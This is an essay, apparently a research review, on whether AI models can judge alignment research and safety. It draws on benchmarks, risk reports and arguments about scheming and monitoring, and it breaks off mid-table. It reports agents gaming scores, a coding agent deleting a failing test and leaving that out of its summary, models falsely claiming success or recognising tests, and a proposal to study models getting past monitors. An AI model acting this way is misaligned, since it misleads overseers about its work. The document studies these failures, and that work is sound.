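When card payments are failing, the evidence supports dividing the work between the model and the engineer. The model can search the logs, compare regions and list recent changes before the engineer has reached a computer, and it probably does this better than a person. The engineer should consider the model's theory of the cause, especially for a single fault with good records, but should also ask what else would produce the same graph. If the suspected cause is a feature that someone switched on an hour ago, the model can switch it off. The model should wait for the engineer before restarting the database, because a restart might destroy the evidence.

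## How well do models judge alignment research?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, may spend months on a project before learning it was a poor choice, whereas an engineer who restarts a database usually learns within minutes whether it helped. Experience is supposed to make researchers better at avoiding poor projects. This skill is part of what they call research taste.

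### What research taste covers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. For example, a researcher who wants to stop a model from lying has to decide which kind of lying is worth studying, design an experiment that could show whether a fix works, and judge whether a three-point improvement is real or noise.

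Research taste looks like tacit knowledge because people seem to learn it from experience and find it hard to define. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) say in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that even experts need substantial experience to learn to predict which ideas will succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked researchers to score AI safety proposals from 1 to 5 and defined the scale mainly by comparison with people. A 5 was an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher, and a 3 was one that would seem normal "if a MATS scholar pitched it to you over lunch" (MATS is a fellowship for AI safety researchers). Someone who has never met a MATS scholar can understand this definition and still not know which proposals deserve a 3.

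AI companies already delegate a good deal of research to models. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate is for August, when people were still supervising the work, and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a measure of how much of the work AI does, which is different from how good its choices are. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

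Anthropic has also tested Claude's choices at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude "matched the human's judgment" on the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the article also describes the test as measuring whether Claude could pick a better step than the human, so it is unclear whether 64% is how often Claude agreed with the researcher or how often it did at least as well. The distinction matters because agreeing with a researcher shows good judgment only if the researcher's choice was good.

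### Choosing experiments when there is a score

TasteVal avoids this problem by scoring results. It gives models and human experts the same eight AI research problems and measures how far each gets. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these problems secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they published a similar, unused one. In it, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about 5 billion, drawn from raw web pages in nine languages. A small model trained on the selection is then tested on how well it predicts well-written text in all nine. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and both languages count equally, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages. The researcher also has to decide how much spam to remove and which of these questions to investigate first.

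The person or model being tested only describes experiments, so that taste can be judged separately from programming skill. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours overall.

The main measure is how much processor time a model needs to match the experts. If an expert's best score took 40 hours and a model reached it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts tried each task, and only the best attempt counted. The experts were paid to read up on the subject beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

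The best of the 20 models, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models used to double about every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled about every three. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The speed at which models reach a good result has therefore recently grown much faster than their ability to improve on it.

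The figure of 2.3 is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers differ greatly between them. Still, this is good evidence that a model can choose experiments at least as well as capable people when it has a clear goal and rapid feedback.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. For example, if identical runs differ by 0.5 points, a gain of 0.3 points may be luck. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Anthropic's researchers had to make the same kind of judgment to interpret their virology scores.

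Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions were similar, with 20% tuning a known method, 72% combining several and 8% modifying one. Forty hours on one processor may not be enough to invent something new.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention more directly. They asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. In that technique, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents achieved at most 15% of the technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. These are early results for one technique, but they suggest that models are much weaker at finding new methods than at using existing ones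 well.

TasteVal also makes research easier than usual because researchers see a score for each attempt. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid both the score and how they would calculate it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts never tried the harder version, so their performance might have fallen as much.

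Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly tested itself on training data it had set aside, which often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Choosing a good measure of progress itself takes taste, and researchers outside a benchmark usually have to do it first.

### Fixing alignment failures that can be measured

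Some alignment problems already have reasonable tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that work on ten such problems. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to improve a small open model:

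- They start from a survey of earlier research, which other agents have prepared.
- Each agent proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
- A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for example by training on the test data.
- The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes and receives a score, which the other agents can see.
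- It then tries something else, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. If the original model gets 40% on a test and the method raises this to 70%, the method scores 0.5 because it has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combine the scores from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, so a method that makes no progress on one test gets zero overall. They also disqualify methods that clearly damage the model's knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

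The agents made progress on all ten problems. In each case, their top method also improved the model's performance on a test the agents had never seen, so the gains were not limited to the tests they had practised on.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

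This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and so could not revise them. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. A researcher who saw such a result would normally change a few settings and try again, as the agents could.

The agents' winning method was also the highest-scoring of about 150. If all 150 were equally good and chance typically moved a score by three points, the highest score would probably be about eight points above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people.

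People had also done some of the hardest work before the agents started. They had decided that these ten failures mattered, and had chosen and checked the tests. The agents had no opportunity to notice a failure outside these ten, or to object that a test of deception measured something else.

The study is therefore better evidence about search than about taste. An agent that can try 150 ideas needs much less foresight than a researcher who can try only one. Chen and colleagues also ran 30 searches that each began with a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need a researcher to tell them where to start, at least on problems with a large literature. But agents given a human idea could abandon it after a fair try, which would tend to make the groups more alike.

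The literature seems to have helped a good deal. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the survey of earlier research cut the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, and preventing the agents from reading one another's results cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Single runs can't establish much, but the pattern makes sense because the agents got their initial ideas from reading and learned by trying them which ones worked.

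Some agents also learned through practice to exploit the scoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the study's reported winning methods came from cheating.

In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. About 2,400 examples raised that version's alignment score to 65%, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The score covers only the same ten problems, so it doesn't show that the two versions would be almost equally safe. Anthropic's training may also have dealt with problems outside those ten.

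### Predicting which idea will work

Someone with good taste should be able to guess which of two ideas will work better before anyone tries them. Wen and colleagues tested this ability in a language model, using pairs of ideas from published AI papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model. Each paper's results showed which idea did better on most of its tests. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one newer idea.

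The trained system was right 77% of the time. Untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. On a harder set of 45 pairs, the system scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. Choosing the best expert for each topic, with hindsight, would have scored 60%. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, less than people would spend when planning a project. Even so, their poor result is a reason not to assume that experience in a field makes someone good at predicting its results.

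The system didn't seem to rely on obvious shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. The experts often preferred an idea with more complicated mathematics even when it was ineffective, and the system made this mistake less often. On unpublished projects, which it could not have seen, it was right 63.6% of the time. The test was small, but it suggests that 77% may be too optimistic for new work.

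Wen and colleagues also trained the model in two ways. Training it on outcomes alone raised its accuracy from 51% to 77%. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering, using reasoning it had produced itself, resulted in an accuracy of only 48%. So the model learned something from the outcomes that it could not learn from its own explanations, much as a person might acquire a skill they can't describe. But the explanations came from a model that had been guessing, and many were probably wrong even when they led to the right answer. Sound explanations from good researchers might have helped.

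Practice may explain why the system beat the experts. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition include plenty of feedback, and few researchers ever get to check their guesses against the outcomes of 6,000 comparisons.

Predicting exact scores is harder than picking a winner. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given the earlier results from the same run. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of naively guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the best accuracy that random variation would allow. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it around October 2030.

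Other researchers have trained models on citations, treating them as a sign of lasting value. Citations are plentiful and reflect what scientists found worth discussing, but discredited work can also be widely cited, as Wakefield's vaccine paper was. A model trained this way may learn what attracts attention, including from critics, and would need other evidence to learn which work is sound.

Predictions are also more useful if we can reliably tell which ones to doubt. In SciPredict, a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, human experts were better than models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Suppose an expert and a model are each right 60% of the time, and a laboratory can run only half of the experiments. The expert can point out the doubtful predictions, so the laboratory can run those experiments and rely on the expert for the rest. If the model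 expresses equal confidence in every prediction, the laboratory can't tell which experiments to run. For safety research, knowing which predictions to doubt may matter more than a slight increase in accuracy.

### When expert opinion is the only measure

Many questions in alignment research have no known answer to look up. For example, a project on preventing deception by future models may depend on how those models will behave, which nobody can test yet. Judging such a project in advance is a fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and competent experts may disagree. TASTE therefore compares models' judgments with those of experts.

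Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out what questions might have prompted 93 real proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme. After adding some questions of their own and discarding others, they had 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote new proposals for each question, and the researchers kept three per question, or 135 in total. One proposal was to study whether a model can get past a monitoring system more easily after working inside it and noticing details such as delays.

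Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals and said how confident they were. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of a researcher from the other pair.

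| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion did not change that. But discussion did make strong confidence a better sign that others would agree. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not have this effect, so the conversation itself seems to have added something, as Collins would expect. The samples are small, though, and the last row of the table comes from only 18 comparisons.

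An AI classified 129 disagreements between the researchers, which gives some idea of why they differed. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. A short conversation can resolve both problems. It is less likely to resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave, or the 21% in which researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

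For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they used that researcher's preference as the correct answer for each.

Estimating how well other experts would do was difficult because most pairs combined answers to different questions, and often nobody else had scored both. Baig and colleagues instead took one score for each proposal from people who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which was higher. This matched the correct answer 77% of the time, though the estimate could range from 70% to 82% depending on which repeated proposals they removed. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement.

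### How the models did

None of the 19 models matched that estimate. Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are strong at other kinds of work, scored 51% and 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%.

Even the best score is weak evidence of taste. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score between 40% and 60%, and if all 19 models had guessed, the best of them would probably have scored about 60% too. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it did better than guessing. The newest model in the test came out in July 2026, and several stronger ones have appeared since.

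Some of the errors seem easy to correct. The instructions were to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because every proposal did so well enough. Models often judged on that basis anyway when both proposals addressed the same question. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of pairs with different questions but only 31% of pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

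The models also seemed able to judge novelty but made little use of it when choosing between proposals. When Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel, their answers matched the experts' overall preferences fairly well, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. Yet the models' own overall preferences were almost unrelated to their novelty ratings. They mostly chose the proposal they rated as more important, and their judgments of importance had little to do with the experts' choices.

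Written instructions helped most models. Fable 5 scored 46% without them and 60% with them, so the researchers must have put some of their taste into words. Examples were less reliable. When Baig and colleagues showed the models about 90 other proposals with the experts' scores and comments, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 48% to 54%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest they often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

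### What agreement with experts is worth

A model that matched the experts on TASTE could save them time by sorting hundreds of proposals and passing on those that an experienced researcher would probably want to read. Agreement with the experts is the right measure for this purpose, as long as they represent the people who will use the results. TASTE is weak on this point because one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers.

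Agreement doesn't show that the preferred proposals would lead to better research, since nobody carried them out. Experts can also be confidently wrong, as many were about matrix multiplication. If the experts in TASTE share a mistaken belief about how future AIs will behave, a more accurate model will score lower for disagreeing with them. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this concern, because their experts' majority vote matched the real results no better than chance.

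The 77% also overstates how much shared taste there is to learn. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which an expert had a strong and clear preference. On the full set, experts hardly agreed at all. One reason may be that an AI wrote every proposal and another round of selection removed the worst, so the remaining differences were small. Proposals from many people might be easier to rank.

Human reviewers have trouble with real proposals too. In December 2025, the researchers secretly entered two AI-written proposals, which they had picked from 40, in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship. One came last, and the other ranked 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that an AI had written either. The 37th-place ranking could mean that models can already produce a respectable idea if a person helps choose it, or that busy reviewers can't tell a respectable idea from one that only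 looks respectable, but two proposals are too few to decide between these explanations.

The same uncertainty applies to deciding whether a new model is safe to release. A company can score a model on how well it chooses experiments, fixes measured failures or predicts results, and the best models now match or beat people at some of these tasks. None of these studies asked a model for an overall safety assessment. TASTE comes closest, but only because it relies on expert opinion, as such an assessment would. Chen and colleagues kept to problems with fixed tests, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned that flawed human judgment can let an automated researcher's errors go undetected.

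Researchers could make TASTE more informative by carrying out a sample of the proposals, including some that the experts rejected, to see which produce useful results. This would cost far more than collecting opinions. For some projects, the results would show clearly whether the proposal worked. A method for detecting deception, for example, can be tested on a known case of deception. For other projects, experts would still have to decide whether the results had improved safety.

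## Who can tell whether a model's safety judgment is sound?

A language model can write a confident, well-organised account of an outage whether or not it has found the cause, so its fluency is weak evidence of sound judgment. With people, the way they talk about their work is usually a fair guide to whether they are good at it. An engineer who can discuss database faults in detail, including the awkward exceptions, has almost certainly spent years around them, because people, unlike models, have no quicker way to learn to talk like that.

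In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent had to update a project's tests after a change to the software. When it couldn't get one of them to work, it deleted that test and then reported that it had converted the tests. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, the working text that a model writes before its answer, but not in its summary. Such cases are uncommon, but someone who reads only the summaries can't tell which ones are misleading.

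### What outsiders look for

Collins and Evans discuss three signs people can use to choose between experts in a field they don't understand: credentials, track record and experience. They think experience is the most useful, since many people with real expertise have no credentials or public track record. None of the three signs works quite the same way for a model as for a person.

A medical degree is reassuring because someone who can pass the exams has usually picked up a great deal that the exams don't cover. The same isn't true of models, whose benchmark scores are good evidence only about tasks much like those in the benchmark. The models that Avena and colleagues tested did far worse on counterintuitive probability puzzles than on textbook exercises, a gap that would be surprising in a person who had mastered the textbook.

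Experience suggests sound judgment in people partly because colleagues correct them for years and may move them to other work if they don't improve. A model may have practised on thousands of simulated faults, which is some evidence of sound judgment. But developers replace their models every few months, and a new model has no record in real work. Its predecessor's good record is weak evidence, because the new training may have changed the habits that made the predecessor reliable.

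A track record is the best way to judge whether a model's safety judgment is sound, and in one respect it works better for models than for people. A company can test a new model on 500 past incidents overnight, before using it on a live system, and no engineer could take such a test. But the test requires known outcomes, which decisions to release an AI model seldom provide.

Outsiders also judge speakers by their manner. Collins and Evans think that people can sometimes judge a scientist much as they judge a politician or a salesman, by noticing evasiveness or a hidden interest. They learn this from a lifetime of dealing with other people, and it may mislead them about a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters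 off*, the company gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. Claude began by pointing out its own conflict of interest. This would be mildly reassuring in a human reviewer, because people often prefer not to mention such things. A model may do it because training rewarded candid-sounding openings, and it is no evidence that the rest of the review is right.

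A specialist could question the model for longer. If Collins and Evans are right, a person who passes a hard enough imitation game probably has sound technical judgment too. But they warn against letting people contribute to a technical debate just because someone has called them interactional experts. The grounds for their expertise have to be established separately. For a person, those grounds are years of conversation with practitioners, but a model that passed the same game would need other evidence.

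### Work that people review badly

The most careful argument that people may be unable to check a model's safety judgment comes from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does much of the research on whether the next generation is safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, a judgment from all the evidence of how likely the new model is to be safe. "Safe" here means not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps assess its successor.

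Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, because they want to show that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

They divide research tasks into crisp ones, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy ones, which don't. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks, while judging a research proposal is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to review. For example, people can reliably say whether a picture shows a bus, though hardly anyone could define exactly what makes it a picture of one.

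Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. Adding more reviewers mostly cancels out their random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

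An overall safety assessment depends on at least two tasks of this kind. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. The first task is to judge how much these results reveal about the model's behaviour in real use. The second is to combine many results that may share the same faults.

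Physicists were able to correct their mistaken belief in the aether because they could keep doing experiments, and being wrong in the meantime did little harm. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This is less of a worry with present models because their misbehaviour is often easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Their argument is mainly about much more capable models, but companies are developing their assessment methods on present ones.

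### Why a model's errors may be harder to find

Human research also contains undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the problem may be worse when AI agents do the work:

- Optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Alien mistakes. Agents may go wrong in ways that no person would, so reviewers don't think to look. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
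- Correlated research. A thousand copies of one model have the same weights and training, and are likely to share blind spots.
- Volume. Agents can produce far more studies than people can, which makes it harder to see how the studies depend on one another.
- Arguments that people can't follow. An agent may rely on concepts that no human reviewer understands.

A hypothetical example shows how optimisation pressure works. Suppose that out of 100 papers by an agent, 20 contain an obvious error and another 10 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 19 errors and miss 11. The developer then trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts. In the next 100 papers, only two contain an obvious error, but ten still contain a subtle one, because reviewers rarely penalised those. Now the reviewers find about three errors and miss about nine.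 The agent seems much better to them, but nearly as many errors as before reach the safety assessment.

The evidence for the five reasons is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite companies' own figures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of attempts. This shows that training can produce work that only looks successful. But the companies caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how many errors people miss.

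Optimisation pressure and correlated research are the most convincing reasons, because they follow from the way developers make models. Alien mistakes may be easier to catch, because no person would make them. A reviewer who saw that file name, for example, would probably notice the problem at once. Arguments beyond human understanding are mostly a problem for the future. The main question is whether AI research contains more errors than human research after both have passed the same human review, and nobody has yet measured this.

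### Ten studies with one assumption

Correlated evidence can make an assessment badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a new model isn't scheming but share an assumption nobody has noticed. They don't estimate the resulting error, but a simple calculation shows how large it can be.

Suppose that before any tests, researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. They run ten studies, and none finds any sign of it. A model that isn't scheming would always pass. A scheming model that can't tell it is being tested would have a 50% chance of passing each study. The researchers think there is a 10% chance that the model can tell, in which case it would pass every study even if it were scheming.

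Taken alone, a single study would give a scheming model a clean result 55% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1). Someone who treats the studies as independent multiplies this figure by itself ten times and gets about 0.0025. But the model can either recognise tests or it can't, so the 10% doubt applies to all ten studies at once. The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that the model is scheming:

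| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Before any studies | 20% (1 in 5) |
| Ten clean results, wrongly treated as independent | 0.06% (about 1 in 1,600) |
| Ten clean results with the shared doubt | 2.5% (about 1 in 41) |

The risk is about 39 times as high as the careless calculation suggests, although nobody misreported a study and everyone knew about the 10% doubt. More studies of the same kind would hardly help, since the risk would still be about 2.4% after 100 clean results. Investigating whether the model can recognise tests would help much more. If this reduced the doubt from 10% to 1%, the original ten results would bring the risk down to about 0.3%. An agent that produces hundreds of similar studies may therefore add very little to the evidence while making it look overwhelming.

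Real assessments are harder because nobody knows the numbers to use in the calculation. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, mainly about how likely the company's alignment assessment was to detect a problem. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Unwritten shared assumptions are a worse problem, since no one can include them in the calculation.

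### Judging the work or the worker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check the physics or find out who wrote it and how. Most people can only do the second, and most real evaluations involve some of both.

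The gravitational wave physicists who ignored a fringe paper judged it largely by process, since many of their reasons concerned the author, the author's record and the journal. Credentials and experience are also evidence about process. Researchers reviewing a colleague's paper normally have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get the right answer and not just to please them. Carlsmith points out that this kind of evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so people have to rely more on checking the output, which Bowkis and colleagues think people do badly.

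But models also allow some checks on process that would be impractical or intolerable with people. A company can keep a record of everything an agent wrote and did, run the agent again from the same starting point, or change one detail of the evidence and see whether its conclusion changes. In Zhang's example, the agent's reasoning revealed the deleted test that its summary left out. Chen and colleagues also checked process, by having a monitor read their agents' code. Such checks can catch cheating and carelessness, but they are less likely to catch an honest mistake that the agent, the monitor and the people reading the logs would all make.

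### Is the problem as bad as it sounds?

Checking work is often easier than doing it. The proof checker Lean can quickly verify a proof that mathematicians failed to find for years, and a reviewer can rerun an experiment they couldn't have invented. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary science of this kind, and that people have a fairly good record of evaluating it. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking about it, and where alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is any good. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest.

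This is a good answer for many individual studies. It helps less with the final assessment, because checking whether a study is relevant takes much the same judgment as deciding that in the first place. A reviewer can confirm every number in the ten clean studies and still not ask whether the model knew about the tests.

Researchers can also test models on questions whose answers are already known, as Bowkis and colleagues recommend. They suggest, for example, giving a model the notes from research projects finished after its training data ends, and seeing whether it can continue the projects as well as the people did. They also suggest using tasks that a specialist can mark but a non-specialist can't, and measuring how much different methods of review help the non-specialist. Such tests would reveal a good deal about a model's judgment, but they cover only questions that people have managed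 to settle, and the model's judgment matters most on questions that people can't settle.

The same difficulty affects attempts to train better judgment. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will also learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may become excellent at predicting the results of flawed tests. Breaking a hard question into easier ones could help with individual claims. For instance, two AIs could debate the question while a person judges a single disputed step. But Bowkis and colleagues know of no such method that properly combines uncertain, correlated answers.

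Human assessments have many of the same faults, because people also share assumptions, want approval and overlook what their colleagues overlook. The experts in TASTE hardly agreed with one another about research proposals. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating its research. To be useful, a model needs only to have fewer of these faults than the people it would replace, or different ones, so that the model and people can catch some of each other's mistakes.

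This reply is a strong argument against simply trusting a committee. It doesn't fully answer Bowkis and colleagues, who accept that people make these errors but argue that models will make them in ways that are harder to detect. A company that replaced ten reviewers with ten copies of a model might also lose the disagreement that led someone to recheck a judgment.

### What a published report leaves out

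In the overall safety assessment in its August report, Anthropic argues from eight main claims that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions is low. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But the claims did not settle the final rating, because somebody had to decide how far to trust them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised a risk rating to reflect uncertainty, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

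Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

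The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A model or a person with excellent judgment would probably have thought better of the monitoring after reading only the public report. They would have lacked a kind of relational tacit knowledge, since Anthropic had written the examples down but kept them private. A poor assessment can therefore result from missing evidence rather than poor judgment, so anyone comparing a model's assessment with an expert's should first make sure that both saw the same evidence.

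The examples did not change the reviewers' view that the risk was low, because they based that view mostly on what the models could not do. But they can't rely on that for long if models keep improving. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, the quality of the monitoring matters much more, and the public thought the monitoring was better than it was.

By November, METR had far more access, as Anthropic had started giving a METR team what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The private version of Anthropic's report seems to have expressed less certainty than the public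 one here too. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher.

Even with more access, evaluators still needed judgment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither they nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers can't check METR's reasoning against that evidence, so they have to judge METR by its record, expertise and independence.

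### A test for judgment

To find out whether a model has sound judgment or is only fluent, researchers would need to record its judgments before any participant knows the answers, then compare them with what turned out to be true. Nobody has run such a test on overall safety assessments, although all the components of one exist.

The cases would have to be ones that could not have been in the model's training data. Some could be recent incidents, presented with only the evidence the engineer had when deciding, with the same misleading graphs and gaps in the logs. Others could be unpublished experiments that another team is about to repeat. To come closer to a release decision, researchers could train hidden faults into some small models but not others, and provide a set of test results for each. In some sets, several studies should depend on the same broken tool, to test whether anyone notices.

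Three groups would judge every case from the same evidence: the model, experienced practitioners, and articulate people who have read about the field but never worked in it. If the articulate outsiders do as well as the practitioners, the cases don't require experience and the researchers need better ones. Everyone would give a decision, a probability that the system is dangerous, and a short explanation. They could also say what further evidence they want, since asking for the right log is often better than guessing.

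An editor then puts the explanations into a common style, as Collins and Evans did with answers in the imitation game, and other experts rate them without knowing who wrote them or what happened. The important figure is how much higher the experts rate explanations of right decisions than explanations of wrong ones. Suppose the practitioners' explanations average 7 out of 10 when the decision was right and 5 when it was wrong, while the model's average 8 either way. The model's explanations sound better, but they don't help a reviewer spot its mistakes.

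Confidence needs a score too. A common one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for dangerous, 0 for safe). Lower is better. Suppose 20 of 100 systems are dangerous. Two models flag the same 20 systems, of which 12 are dangerous, and so both miss the same eight. They differ only in how sure they are:

| | Probability for flagged systems | Probability for the rest | Brier score |
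|---|---|---|---|
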